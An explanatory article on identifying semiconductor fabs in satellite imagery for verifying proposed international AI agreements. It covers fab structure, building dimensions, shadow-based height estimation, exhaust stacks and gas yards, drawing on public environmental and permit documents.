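# Distinguishing semiconductor fabs from other factories in satellite imagery

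## What a chip fab is and what the analyst is asked to find

A semiconductor fab is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of crystalline silicon. Satellites can photograph a fab anywhere on Earth, but only from the outside, and from above it can resemble a warehouse, a data centre or a factory for television screens. Since about 2023, researchers have drafted possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would limit or monitor the production of advanced chips. A state that joined such an agreement might build an undeclared fab. Several of these researchers suggest using satellite imagery to find it, and how well that would work depends on how different a fab looks from other buildings.

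### From blank wafer to working computer

A fab starts with a blank silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer, coat the film with a light-sensitive layer, and project a pattern onto that layer, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed, or drive impurities into the silicon to change how it conducts. The plant repeats this cycle many times until the wafer carries a grid of identical chips. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take two or three months.

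The features on a chip are so small that a speck of dust can ruin it. Chips are therefore made in a cleanroom, where filters keep the number of airborne particles below a set limit. Making them also requires acids, solvents, toxic and flammable gases, very pure water and large amounts of nitrogen. These needs matter more to the imagery analyst than the chips do, because much of the equipment that meets them is outdoors or on the roof.

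The industry calls wafer fabrication the "front end" and packaging the "back end". Packaging often happens in another plant, sometimes in another country. Workers and machines cut the wafer into single chips, mount each one on a base with electrical contacts, and seal it. Packaging plants also have clean areas, but they tolerate more dust and need far less chemical supply. A data centre holds finished chips in racks and manufactures nothing. It has to power and cool the chips, so its outdoor equipment is mostly cooling units, transformers and backup generators. Most of what AI researchers have written about finding hidden facilities from space concerns data centres, and little of it can be applied to fabs without further argument.

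### Why AI agreements raise the question

The most detailed treaty text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under Article VI, an international technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Any production the body could not track would stop. The article is also meant to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain, which could include an undeclared fab. The draft leaves monitoring methods to a future annex, but it defines "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own remote surveillance, as including satellites and thermal imagery.

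An earlier paper, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), examines how methods from nuclear arms control might apply to chips. A state could make AI chips in secret by under-reporting a declared fab's output, installing undeclared machines in a declared fab, or building a secret fab. Satellite images help mainly with the last of these. To detect secret fabs, Baker suggested that states use national technical means to look for signs of construction, monitor sales by the firms that supply fabs, and resolve suspicions about particular sites with short-notice "challenge inspections". He offered the scheme as an illustration of how verification could work, not as a policy recommendation.

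Satellite images may show the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a building whose size, location, heat and security all fit a uranium enrichment plant. According to Baker's account of the nuclear record, such evidence is typically only suggestive, and the agency wants something firmer before it accuses a state. By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them it started mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies' tips. On that precedent, an analyst looking for fabs would produce a list of places worth inspecting.

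Later papers repeat the suggestion and add little to it. The summary of *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists semiconductor manufacturing alongside data centres as something remote sensing can detect "via visual and thermal signatures". But the paper's section on remote sensing covers only data centres, describing their specialised cooling units, the movement of computing equipment and the heat of the processors. It doesn't say what a fab's visual or thermal signature would be. The paper is more specific about what inspectors could do inside a fab. For example, they could look for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes and which the newest chips require.

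Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write in a single sentence that satellite imagery may help to detect the construction of data centres, fabs and power infrastructure. They rate the method as highly feasible in under a year. Their caveats are about data centres, which they think analysts may struggle to tell from other industrial buildings. Another short entry proposes that intelligence agencies combine satellites with human sources to find unregistered chip plants, and comments that building a chip supply chain covertly "appears very difficult". For prior work on satellites they cite Wasil and colleagues, as does *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which lists surveillance for new fab construction among its measures. The discussion of remote sensing in Wasil and colleagues' paper is about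 data centres.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less enthusiastic about imagery in general. They list satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary mechanisms, all of which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention. The intended target is again the hidden data centre.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the newest of these papers, makes the strongest claim about fabs. It argues that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and too complex. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to stay true for some years. They think covert fabs would become feasible if weaker chips became enough for a violation, but that even these fabs would be larger and easier to detect than the data centres inspectors would also have to find. They may well be right,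 but their argument rests on size and complexity, not on a study of what fabs look like in images. For data centres, they cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the ones below, but they have no such measurement for fabs. Size is also not enough to identify a fab, because many large buildings that have nothing to do with chips go up every year.

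### Four tasks of rising difficulty

"Detecting a fab" can mean at least four things, and much of the optimism in this literature comes from running them together.

The easiest task is to notice a new industrial site. A person or a program compares images of the same place from two dates and finds a large building where there used to be a field. This takes no knowledge of chips, but it does not show what the building is for.

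Classing the site as a fab is harder. The analyst has to rule out look-alikes, which are other kinds of facilities with enough of the same visible features to pass for a fab. The evidence is in small features around the building, such as tanks, pipes and exhaust equipment. Fabs are also rare. Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. If an analyst checks all the large new buildings in a country, almost none of them will be fabs.

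The analyst may also be asked whether the fab is operating. Some of the proposals depend directly on the answer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, for example, includes the option of shutting down particular fabs and verifying the shutdown by satellite imagery and electricity monitoring. But a finished shell can stand empty for years, and production in a running plant happens indoors, so the analyst depends on side effects such as vapour, traffic and warmth. Images can at least show that a statement is false. According to Baker, Iran once told the IAEA that nothing had happened at a suspected location over a certain period, and the agency replied that commercial satellite images were inconsistent with this. However, activity at a fab does not prove that it is processing wafers. Engineers may be installing machines, or keeping the cleanroom clean while production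 is paused.

The hardest thing to determine is what the fab makes and for whom. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one (the number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology), and treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. Fabs for advanced and less advanced chips all need a cleanroom, process gases and exhaust treatment, and a process that produces AI processors can also produce phone processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they compare chips with missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could stand at a factory gate and weigh or x-ray any vehicle big enough to hold a missile, but an inspector can learn little about a chip's function from its outside. The customer is even harder to identify. The American company NVIDIA designs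 most AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all the most advanced ones, so even an analyst who knows for certain who owns a fab may not know whose chips it makes.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area, or its number of lithography machines, to put an upper bound on how many chips it can make. The machines aren't visible in satellite imagery, but an analyst can use the building's outline to estimate a rough ceiling on output. The outline doesn't show what the building produces.

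### What the images record

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Their images look like ordinary aerial photographs. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and forms an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but its images take training to read. Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, from which analysts estimate temperature. Optical images can occasionally show signs of heat too. Baker mentions roofs where snow doesn't build up in winter as a sign of heat below.

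Ground sample distance and revisit time determine what an analyst can get from any source of satellite imagery. Ground sample distance is the width on the ground of one image pixel. Revisit time is the interval between successive chances to image the same place.

An analyst can detect a fab, in the sense of noticing a big new building, in images far too coarse to identify it. A large but realistic fab might cover 111,500 square metres. At a ground sample distance of 10 metres, each pixel covers 100 square metres, so the building fills about 1,115 pixels, equivalent to a square roughly 33 pixels on a side, and is easy to notice. An exhaust stack two metres across on its roof covers about three square metres, or three hundredths of a pixel, and is too small to make out. At a ground sample distance of half a metre, the stack fills about 13 pixels and the building 446,000. In thermal images with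 a ground sample distance of 100 metres, such as those from the American Landsat satellites, the entire building fills about 11 pixels.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels on a building of 111,500 m² | Pixels on a stack 2 m across |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | about 11 | 0.0003 |
| 10 m | about 1,115 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 m | 446,000 | about 13 |

Coarser imagery has the advantage in revisit time. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land at 10 metres about every five days. If cloud hides a site on two passes out of three, a usable picture arrives about every fifteen days, which is often enough to follow a construction project that lasts years but too seldom to rely on for catching one particular delivery. Commercial satellites with sub-metre detail see a much narrower strip, and their operators generally have to aim them. In practice someone must already have a reason to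 look at the place, which coarse images can provide.

### Reading a factory from its parts

The US Army has taught analysts to identify industries from the air in a course called *Analyze Industries in General and Extraction Industries on Aerial Imagery*. Analysts usually cannot see production itself, so they infer the industry from the components they can see. One part of the course, *Identification Features of Industries in General*, lists what to look for first: coal piles, fuel tanks and electrical substations, then rivers or ponds that could supply water, then settling tanks and waste treatment, and finally stacks, vents, rail lines, docks and roads. The analyst also considers the plant's location, stored raw materials, buildings and equipment, and whether any finished product is visible.

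The analyst uses these observations to work through branching keys that classify a site as extraction, processing or fabrication. Power shovels and mine cars point to extraction. Furnaces, kilns and large outdoor equipment point to processing, which the course divides into chemical, heat and mechanical industries. The analyst recognizes fabrication partly by what is missing. The machines are indoors, and the site has no bulk material, little visible waste and hardly any outdoor equipment apart from cranes. According to the course, some industries show too few components to be identified from outside, and sheds and offices with no part in the main process clutter the view.

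A fab fits this scheme badly. Its production building places it under fabrication, since every machine that touches a wafer is indoors and the wafers arrive in small boxes by truck. But an analyst who strictly applied the key for input materials would classify the fab as a mine, because that key leads to extraction when no inputs are obvious. The key for outdoor equipment leads to a third answer. A fab is surrounded by gas tanks, pipe bridges, cooling towers and scrubbers (equipment that washes acid or toxic gases out of exhaust air), and sometimes tall columns that separate nitrogen from air. These resemble the features of a chemical works listed in the companion course, *Analyze Processing Industries on Aerial Imagery*: closed or tall tanks, buildings joined by pipelines, outdoor towers, and provision for large amounts of power or heat. Unlike a fab, which has one enormous closed building,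 the typical chemical plant in that course has many small buildings on a small plot and runs its main process outdoors.

The analyst has to read the enclosed factory and the chemical plant attached to it as one facility. Wafer fabrication needs both, so this description should fit fabs generally. It also fits factories that make flat-panel displays or solar cells, which use many of the same gases and similar cleanrooms.

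## The main building: cleanroom, subfab and roof

A fab's main building is shaped by the need to keep the air around the wafers almost free of dust and the floor under the machines almost still. Designers usually do this by placing the cleanroom above a level of support equipment and below a level of fans. A satellite image of the finished building shows the roof, the shadow and, in a slanted view, some of the walls. The analyst has to infer the rest from the building's size and height, or from images taken before the roof was built.

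### The levels from bottom to top

The foundations carry heavy machinery and limit how much the building moves. Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Design Guidelines* (2023), which cover research and pilot-production fabs, allow a slab directly on the ground, separate footings, drilled piers or a thick concrete mat. The memory-chip maker Micron plans four fabs at Clay in New York State. Crews there would drill piers into the bedrock and then pour slabs, according to the *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) from the CHIPS Program Office, which administers American subsidies for chip plants. Foundations are visible only while the ground is open, and many other heavy buildings also stand on piers.

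The subfab is the level below the cleanroom that holds pumps, pipes and other support equipment. Many of the machines that process wafers work in a vacuum and so need pumps, which give off heat and vibration. Putting the pumps downstairs helps keep both away from the wafers, and lets technicians repair or replace the pumps without disturbing production. The subfab typically has many closely spaced concrete columns, which are visible from above only until the next floor covers them.

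The waffle slab, above the subfab, is a stiff concrete floor with a grid of ribs or openings. It limits vibration and lets air pass down into the subfab. The machines stand above it on a raised floor, some on special pedestals. The grid is exposed only during part of construction.

The cleanroom and its layout are not visible from outside. *Framing Systems for Microelectronic Facilities* (Charlton, 1997), an American structural engineer's account of the fabs of the day, describes the production area as usually "class 1" or "class 10". The number is a count of half-micrometre particles in a cubic foot of air. In a "ballroom" layout, the cleanroom is one open hall, so the owner can rearrange the machines.

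The fan deck sits above the ballroom and holds air-handling equipment and often transformers and backup power supplies. It rests on the bottom members of long steel trusses, which are frameworks of triangles that can span a wide room without columns. Designers avoid columns in the middle of the cleanroom because they make its floor harder to isolate. Charlton gives the trusses a depth of at least 15 feet (4.6 metres), a full storey, and recommends limiting the depth to about a tenth of the span. A truss of the minimum depth therefore suits a room about 46 metres wide. The trusses stand about 10 metres apart, and construction images can show them as a row of parallel bars until the roof covers them. The finished fan deck is visible mainly as extra building height. A slanted image might also show the roll-up doors and removable wall panels that Charlton mentions at this level, which crews use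 to bring in large equipment.

The roof is the only level that stays visible from above, but satellite images don't show its internal structure or the equipment hanging from it. It is nearly flat, and its beams are heavier than an office roof would need because they support ducts and pipes. The space beneath is often pressurised, so the roof must also resist upward pressure. The demands on it have grown since 1997. Cheshire and Brown (2024), in *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*, explain that robots now carry wafers along overhead tracks and that shelves that once stood on the floor now hang from the ceiling.

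The equipment visible on a fab's roof depends on the owner. Some put large air-handling units there, while others keep them in a separate building. Micron intends to enclose the rooftop equipment at Clay to reduce noise, which could also hide some of it from satellites. The environmental assessment for TSMC's Arizona fabs by NIST, the American standards institute that houses the CHIPS Program Office, includes a commitment to screen or position exhaust points so that people outside the fence can't see them. Such a screen doesn't block the view from directly overhead unless it also has a lid.

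### Why the floor has to be still

Brownjohn's *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities* describes a memory-chip maker that installed electron microscopes to check the tracks on its chips. The microscopes were one floor above the ground in a low building designed for the purpose. Their images wobbled by one or two micrometres, about the width of the tracks. The supplier had specified the microscopes' vibration tolerance poorly, but the underlying fault was that the building swayed.

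Engineers now grade floors with a set of generic vibration criteria, VC-A to VC-E. They measure the floor's root-mean-square velocity in frequency bands a third of an octave wide, and the band with the highest velocity decides the grade. Each step halves the permitted velocity. A floor that reaches 20 micrometres per second in its worst band, for example, meets VC-B but fails VC-C.

| Criterion | Limit, micrometres per second | Finest detail it suits, micrometres |
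|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | 400 | – |
| VC-A | 50 | 8 |
| VC-B | 25 | 3 |
| VC-C | 12.5 | 1 |
| VC-D | 6.25 | 0.3 |
| VC-E | 3.125 | 0.1 |

Vibration limits for sensitive floors have tightened as chip features have shrunk. In *Vibration as a Parameter in the Design of Microelectronic Facilities*, Gordon and Ungar (1983) reported a working limit for fabs of 25 micrometres per second or lower, already a fifth of what a person can feel. Arizona State University asks for VC-E in its manufacturing areas. At a frequency of 10 hertz, a floor that just meets VC-E moves by about 0.05 micrometres. The newest chips have features much smaller than the detail sizes in the table, and their makers also rely on isolation built into the machines and their supports.

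People walking in the cleanroom are one source of vibration, and they show why the floor takes the form it does. Gordon and Ungar give the peak velocity from a footstep as

v = C / (k × f)

where k is the floor's stiffness, f its natural frequency and C a constant that depends on the walker. Charlton's figures follow the same rule. An office floor with a k × f of 500, in his units, moves at up to 16,000 microinches per second, and a fab floor with a k × f of 64,000 moves at 125, which is VC-E. The second floor is 128 times better on both counts.

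A simple beam shows how a designer might achieve that factor of 128. For a beam of fixed cross-section, stiffness falls with the cube of the span and natural frequency with the square, so vibration velocity rises with the fifth power. Halving the distance between columns therefore cuts the vibration by a factor of 32. Doubling the depth of a solid slab makes it eight times stiffer and doubles its frequency, which cuts the vibration by a factor of 16. Real floors gain less because the columns and cross-beams also flex.

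Designers therefore balance column spacing against floor depth. Charlton estimated that a steel floor would need beams spanning only 16 feet (4.9 metres) to come close to a concrete waffle slab. One design in Brownjohn's paper has bays of 9 by 8 metres, similar to an office's, but supports them on columns a metre square. He says the ribs of such floors are typically more than a metre deep. The design's lowest floor vibrations begin at about 20 hertz, and passing trucks put little energy into the ground above roughly 14 hertz. In a simulation, a person walking still moved the floor at about 8 micrometres per second, which meets only the VC-C grade, and a rule-of-thumb formula gave 17.4. Engineers with the full drawings get answers that differ by a factor of two, so an analyst could not determine the floor's grade by measuring the bays in a construction image.

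A second defence against vibration is the isolation joint, a gap that separates the cleanroom's structure from the rest of the building. In some fabs the process floor has its own columns, and the outer building shields it from the wind. Brownjohn warns that such joints may work less well against vibration below 10 hertz. During construction, a joint can appear as two lines of columns unusually close together, until the roof covers it.

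The need to limit vibration is most visible in the layout of the site. Gordon and Ungar identified air-handling equipment as the main source of vibration in a working fab. They wrote that a fab used a hundred times the mechanical power of an ordinary commercial building. Designers still use distance to reduce the effect of this vibration. Cheshire and Brown write that large utility plants must stand apart from the cleanrooms, with their pipes mounted on springs. Arizona State University also recommends putting the fab near the middle of its site, with offices towards the road and utilities and hazardous materials at the back. These rules should produce a large closed building set well back from traffic, with its mechanical equipment in separate buildings, but other industries with delicate equipment have reason to follow them too.

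### How moving air makes the building tall

In a fab with a ballroom, the air travels in a loop. Fans push it through filters in the ceiling, and it flows down through the cleanroom, carrying particles away from the wafers. It then passes through the raised floor and the waffle slab into the subfab, and rises through shafts back to the fans. The fans recirculate most of the air because fresh air would have to be filtered, heated or cooled, and brought to the right humidity.

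Cleanrooms move very large volumes of air. Gordon and Ungar put the airflow in an advanced fab of 1983 at close to 100 cubic feet per minute for each square foot of floor. At that rate, the air sinks at about half a metre per second and would take about ten seconds to fall from a five-metre ceiling to the floor. Modern plants carry wafers in sealed pods and can run slower air through much of the room, so the 1983 figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

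All that air has to travel sideways to reach the return shafts, and it needs space to do so. Take a cleanroom of width W with shafts along both long sides. Air sinks through it at speed u, and half of it flows to each side through a space of height h. If the designer wants to keep the sideways speed down to v, the height has to be

h = u × W / (2 × v)

With u at 0.5 metres per second, a width of 46 metres and an assumed sideways speed of 2.5 metres per second, h is 4.6 metres. A cleanroom twice as wide would need 9.2 metres. The air crosses the building twice, once below the cleanroom and once above it, so both spaces need the extra height. Pipes, pumps and fans take up part of each space, so both must be taller still. The designer can also shorten the air's sideways path by adding return shafts inside the cleanroom, but these take up floor space.

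The formula includes the cleanroom's width but not its length, so a fab can grow longer without growing taller. This may be one reason for an oblong plan. Charlton's own explanation is that the process equipment is laid out in lines.

### The size of real fabs

The best published dimensions are for a fab that Micron planned in Boise, Idaho. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024) describes a four-storey building with a footprint of about 1.2 million square feet (111,500 square metres). About 600,000 square feet of this would be cleanroom, which the office expected to be the largest single cleanroom ever built in the United States. The building would be 160 feet (49 metres) tall, with storeys averaging about 12 metres, perhaps three times the height of an office storey. Micron had to get special permission because the city's height limit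 for the area was 150 feet.

| Building | Levels | Area, m² | Cleanroom, m² | Height, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s fab (Charlton) | 3 | up to 27,900 | 5,600–7,400 | at least 14 (inferred) |
| Design example (Brownjohn) | 5 | – | – | about 40 (inferred) |
| Micron Boise (CHIPS Program Office) | 4 | 111,500 | 55,700 | 49 |

Both inferred heights are rough. The first assumes that each of Charlton's three levels is at least as tall as his 15-foot trusses. The second assumes that each of the five levels in Brownjohn's example is as tall as the 8-metre columns he describes.

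Micron's plans for Clay are on a similar scale. The CHIPS Program Office puts the four fabs' combined factory space at about five million square feet, or 1.25 million each. Intel's older campus at Ocotillo, Arizona, has four million square feet of climate-conditioned space, according to NIST's environmental assessment. That figure covers four working fabs as well as offices and utility buildings. Even if the fabs took up all of it, they would average one million square feet each across all conditioned floors, which is less than Boise's footprint alone.

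TSMC's Arizona site covers 1,129 acres, about 4.6 square kilometres, and is meant to hold three fabs. Three buildings with Boise's footprint would occupy only 7 per cent of that land, so the size of a plot is a poor guide to the size of a fab. According to NIST's assessment, TSMC follows a "copy exact" rule, reproducing its Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, as closely as the site and local regulations allow. An analyst can therefore measure the Tainan buildings and use them as a template for TSMC's other fabs. This method would help much less with a builder who has no public fabs to compare.

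Charlton also gives the ratio of length to width as 1.8:1 to 3:1. For a rectangular building, dividing the area by this ratio and taking the square root gives the width. A building of 111,500 square metres with a ratio of 2:1 is about 236 metres wide and 472 metres long. At 1.8:1 it would measure about 249 by 448 metres, and at 3:1 about 193 by 578 metres.

The ratio is easy to measure even in coarse images. With 10-metre pixels, the 2:1 building is about 47 pixels long and 24 wide, and an error of one pixel in each direction gives a ratio between about 1.9 and 2.1. But Charlton was reporting an engineer's experience of American fabs in the 1990s, not a survey, and many other industrial buildings fall within the same range, so the ratio alone can't identify a fab or rule one out.

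Fabs have grown far more than their basic design has changed. Boise's footprint is four times Charlton's largest figure, so if both buildings have the same proportions, the new one is twice as long and twice as wide. Its cleanroom is seven to ten times as large. One set of trusses could hardly span it, because a single-level cleanroom of 55,700 square metres with a 2:1 plan would be 167 metres across and, by Charlton's rule of thumb, would need trusses nearly 17 metres deep. A building on this scale needs intermediate rows of columns, with the air returning through several sets of shafts. The fourth storey in modern fabs is often a second support level, which separates the pumps directly under the cleanroom from the heavier utilities below.

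### Measuring the height from a shadow

A single image from straight overhead shows length and width but not height. If the sun is out, the analyst can get the height from the shadow:

height = shadow length × tangent of the sun's elevation

A building's height equals the length of its shadow on level ground multiplied by the tangent of the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon. The elevation normally comes with the image, or the analyst can calculate it from the date, time and location. When the sun is 30 degrees up, a building with an 84.5-metre shadow is 48.8 metres tall (84.5 × 0.577).

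The analyst has to measure the shadow along the direction of the sunlight, from the foot of a corner to the tip of that corner's shadow. Measuring straight out from the wall gives too short a length unless the sunlight is perpendicular to the wall.

Height estimates from shadows are more accurate when the sun is low. With the sun at 30 degrees, a one-metre error in the shadow's length changes the height by about 0.6 metres. At 60 degrees, a 49-metre fab's shadow is only 28 metres long, and the same error changes the height by 1.7 metres. Even coarse images can give a usable estimate in winter. With 10-metre pixels and the sun at 30 degrees, a one-pixel error changes the height by about 6 metres, which is small enough to distinguish the fab from a 15-metre shed.

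Sloping ground also distorts the height estimate. If the land falls away from the building by 2 metres in every 100, the shadow lengthens and the simple formula overstates the Boise fab's height by nearly 2 metres. Equipment near the edge of the roof can add its own shadow to the building's. In an image taken at an angle, the building itself may hide the start of the shadow.

An analyst cannot tell from a building's height how many floors it has. A 49-metre building might be a four-storey fab, a twelve-storey office block or a single tall hall. But the analyst can compare the height with the building's outline. A closed building that is very wide and nearly 50 metres tall encloses a great deal of space, and a fab's air loop is one possible reason for it.

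### Fabs that do not fit the pattern

Older plants are smaller. Charlton wrote when the largest wafers in regular production were 200 millimetres across, and the three-level building he describes is typical of that generation. A search limited to footprints of 100,000 square metres would miss every fab in his account. Such buildings also outlast their first use. Motorola built a fab in Tempe, Arizona, in 1996, and Arizona State University now uses it for research and small-scale production.

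Other owners stack cleanrooms to save land. Each production level then needs its own support space below and its own air supply above, so the building grows taller while the outline stays the same. The upper cleanroom is also harder to protect from vibration. An analyst who relied on the outline alone would underestimate how much such a fab can make. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use floor area to put an upper bound on a fab's possible output, and that calculation has to include every cleanroom level. A tall shadow can be a sign of a second level but can't confirm it. Some upper-floor cleanrooms also aren't used to make chips. At Boise, Micron planned a separate building of 670,000 square feet, with 85,000 square feet of cleanroom on its upper floor, solely for testing finished wafers.

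A hidden fab is hardest to find inside an existing building. A fab can be built without a subfab, using a "bay and chase" layout in which narrow clean bays alternate with service corridors on the same level. The corridors hold the support equipment and carry the returning air. Arizona State University notes that this layout costs less than an elevated cleanroom but is harder to expand or rearrange. The university prefers it for lithography, whose machines are especially sensitive to vibration. A builder could pour a thick new slab inside a warehouse, put the pumps on separate, isolated slabs and leave the roof and walls unchanged. The fab would be small by modern standards, and the building's shape would not reveal it, so an analyst would have to rely on the gas, exhaust and utility equipment outside.

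A building can also have the form of a fab but no production inside. NIST assumed that without federal money for equipment, Intel would make the shells of its unfinished Fabs 52 and 62 weathertight, install no machines, and perhaps look for other uses for the buildings. With the money, Intel would equip both shells and also put new machines into its existing Fab 42 so that it could make more advanced chips, a change that might not be visible in satellite images.

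## Exhaust, gas, chemical and utility plant around the building

A fab needs a lot of equipment around it to supply the process indoors and treat its waste. Based on areas listed by the CHIPS Program Office, the gas, chemical, water, cooling and electrical plant on Micron's planned campus at Clay would cover about 0.92 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of the four fabs.

Air permit applications are a good public source on this equipment because they give the height and width of the outlets that release pollutants. Trinity Consultants' *Micron Clay Air Permit Application / Modeling Report* (2025) gives these dimensions for the first two fabs at Clay. They are design figures, and Construction Dive reports that the first fab will not open until 2030.

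### Five kinds of exhaust

A fab can't safely send all its waste gas through one duct, because acid vapours and ammonia react to form salts that clog pipes, and solvent vapours can catch fire. Micron plans five separate exhaust systems at Clay, for acid, ammonia, solvent, general exhaust and chemical vapour deposition (CVD), which grows thin films on the wafer from reactive gases.

Each system except general exhaust has its own type of cleaning equipment. In an acid scrubber, the exhaust passes through wet packing, where water absorbs the acid and an alkali neutralises it. An ammonia scrubber works the same way but uses an acid instead of an alkali. For solvents, Micron plans regenerative catalytic thermal oxidisers, which burn the vapour over a catalyst and use the heat to warm the incoming gas. CVD exhaust can contain leftover silane, which reacts in the ducts or in an oxidiser to form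 solid silicon dioxide. Burning fluorinated gases produces hydrogen fluoride, an acid that then needs scrubbing.

Several machines in one part of the fab feed a shared duct, called a header, which leads to a series of similar cleaning units, each with its own stacks. From above, this should appear as rows of identical outlets, unlike the single tall chimney of a power station. Micron also plans spare units, so some stacks will be idle at any moment. An analyst who sees no exhaust from one stack can't conclude that the fab has stopped.

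The rows may be a fairly durable feature, though the evidence for this is one company's statement about its industry. Micron says in its permit application that its chemicals will change with its products, but it calls the exhaust types typical of the industry and doesn't expect them to change much.

### Stack sizes in pixels

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a public entry on the project. EPA's *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing* lists stacks 3.45 to 51.94 metres high and 0.15 to 7.32 metres wide. These ranges cover every source on the site, including boilers and backup engines, so an analyst shouldn't take them as the sizes of process stacks. Trinity Consultants' figures match the sizes to the equipment:

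| Outlet | Entries for two fabs | Height above ground, m | Width, m | Pixels across at 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab, acid exhaust | 80 | 46.94 | 1.27 | 4.2 |
| Fab, general exhaust | 80 | 46.94 | 1.07 | 3.6 |
| Fab, solvent exhaust fan | 72 | 46.94 | 1.02 | 3.4 |
| Fab, ammonia exhaust | 32 | 46.94 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| Fab, CVD exhaust (pairs) | 32 | 51.94 | 0.66 per pipe | 2.2 |
| Fab, solvent oxidiser | 72 | 46.94 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
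| Hazardous materials building, oxidiser | 16 | 30.88 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Utility building, cooling tower | 210 | 30.75 | 5.84 | 19 |
| Gas yard, cooling tower | 12 | 12.80 | 7.32 | 24 |
| Gas yard, generator | 4 | 3.45 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

The tallest stacks carry CVD exhaust from the fab, and the lowest outlets are on generators in the gas yard. The gas yard's cooling towers have the widest openings. The oxidiser outlets on the hazardous materials buildings and some solvent vents at the water treatment plant are the narrowest.

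The CVD width needs a small correction. These stacks stand in pairs within one diameter of each other, so Trinity Consultants modelled each pair as a single stack with the same total area. For two equal pipes of width d, the combined width is

D = √2 × d

The modelled width of 0.93 metres is a combined width, so each pipe is 0.66 metres across. The cooling tower widths are similarly uncertain because each entry stands for two units. If 7.32 metres is also a combined width, each opening is about 5.2 metres across and spans 17 pixels rather than 24 at 0.3 metres per pixel.

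At a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, close to the finest that commercial satellites commonly offer, the narrowest vent covers about a fifth of a pixel and is effectively invisible. The main process stacks are three or four pixels wide, enough to show up as rows of dots on a plain roof. But acid and general exhaust stacks differ in width by less than one pixel, so an analyst can't tell them apart by size. At half a metre, even an acid stack covers only about five pixels in area.

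Stack heights in a permit can also be misleading because they are measured from the ground, not the roof. The CHIPS Program Office gives the fabs a typical height of 148 feet (45.1 metres), so an acid stack would rise only about 1.8 metres above the roof, less than some of the small penthouses there, and a CVD stack about 6.8 metres. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the acid stack would cast a 3.2-metre shadow on the roof and the CVD stack an 11.8-metre one, or 11 and 39 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel.

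Shadow length is therefore a better clue to CVD exhaust than width, at least at Clay. Measuring it requires a clear stretch of roof, which the enclosures that Micron plans around its rooftop equipment could obstruct. A one-metre error in the roof height would more than halve or double some estimates for the short stacks, but would affect those for the tall ones much less.

### Gas yards and air separation columns

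Fabs use large amounts of nitrogen to flush machines and keep air away from wafers. A big fab may make its nitrogen on site in an air separation plant, which compresses air, removes water and carbon dioxide, and cools the rest until it begins to liquefy. A tall column then separates the gases by boiling point. At normal pressure nitrogen boils at −196 °C, argon at −186 °C and oxygen at −183 °C, so nitrogen collects at the top and oxygen at the bottom. An insulated casing called a cold box encloses the coldest equipment.

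Each of Clay's four gas yards would cover about 42,300 square metres and have columns 170 feet (51.8 metres) tall, higher than the fab's roof. From straight overhead, a column is a small shape among tanks and pipes, but its shadow is much easier to find. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the shadow is about 90 metres long, or 30 pixels at a ground sample distance of 3 metres. A moderately coarse winter image may therefore be more useful than a sharp one taken near noon in summer.

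The yard also contains storage tanks and vaporisers, which warm stored liquid until it turns back into gas. Operators typically keep this equipment in reserve for when the separation plant stops or demand peaks. Trinity Consultants list eight vaporiser exhausts for the first two fabs and assume that no more than four vaporisers run at once. An idle vaporiser is therefore normal and is little help in judging whether the fab is working.

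The gas plant may belong to a company other than the fab's owner. At TSMC's Arizona site, two gas suppliers are building their own plants at the western end, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024). Gas can also arrive by pipeline from off site. A smaller fab can have liquid nitrogen delivered by truck, so the analyst would see tanks and vaporisers but no air separation column. Steelworks and chemical plants also use these columns, so a column is evidence of heavy gas use, not specifically of chipmaking.

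### Chemical stores and tanker bays

A hazardous materials building keeps flammable and toxic supplies away from the people and machines in the fab. Micron plans eight at Clay. The CHIPS Program Office gives each a footprint of 525,000 square feet, but that figure matches its total of 2.1 million square feet only if it covers two buildings, which would make each about 24,400 square metres.

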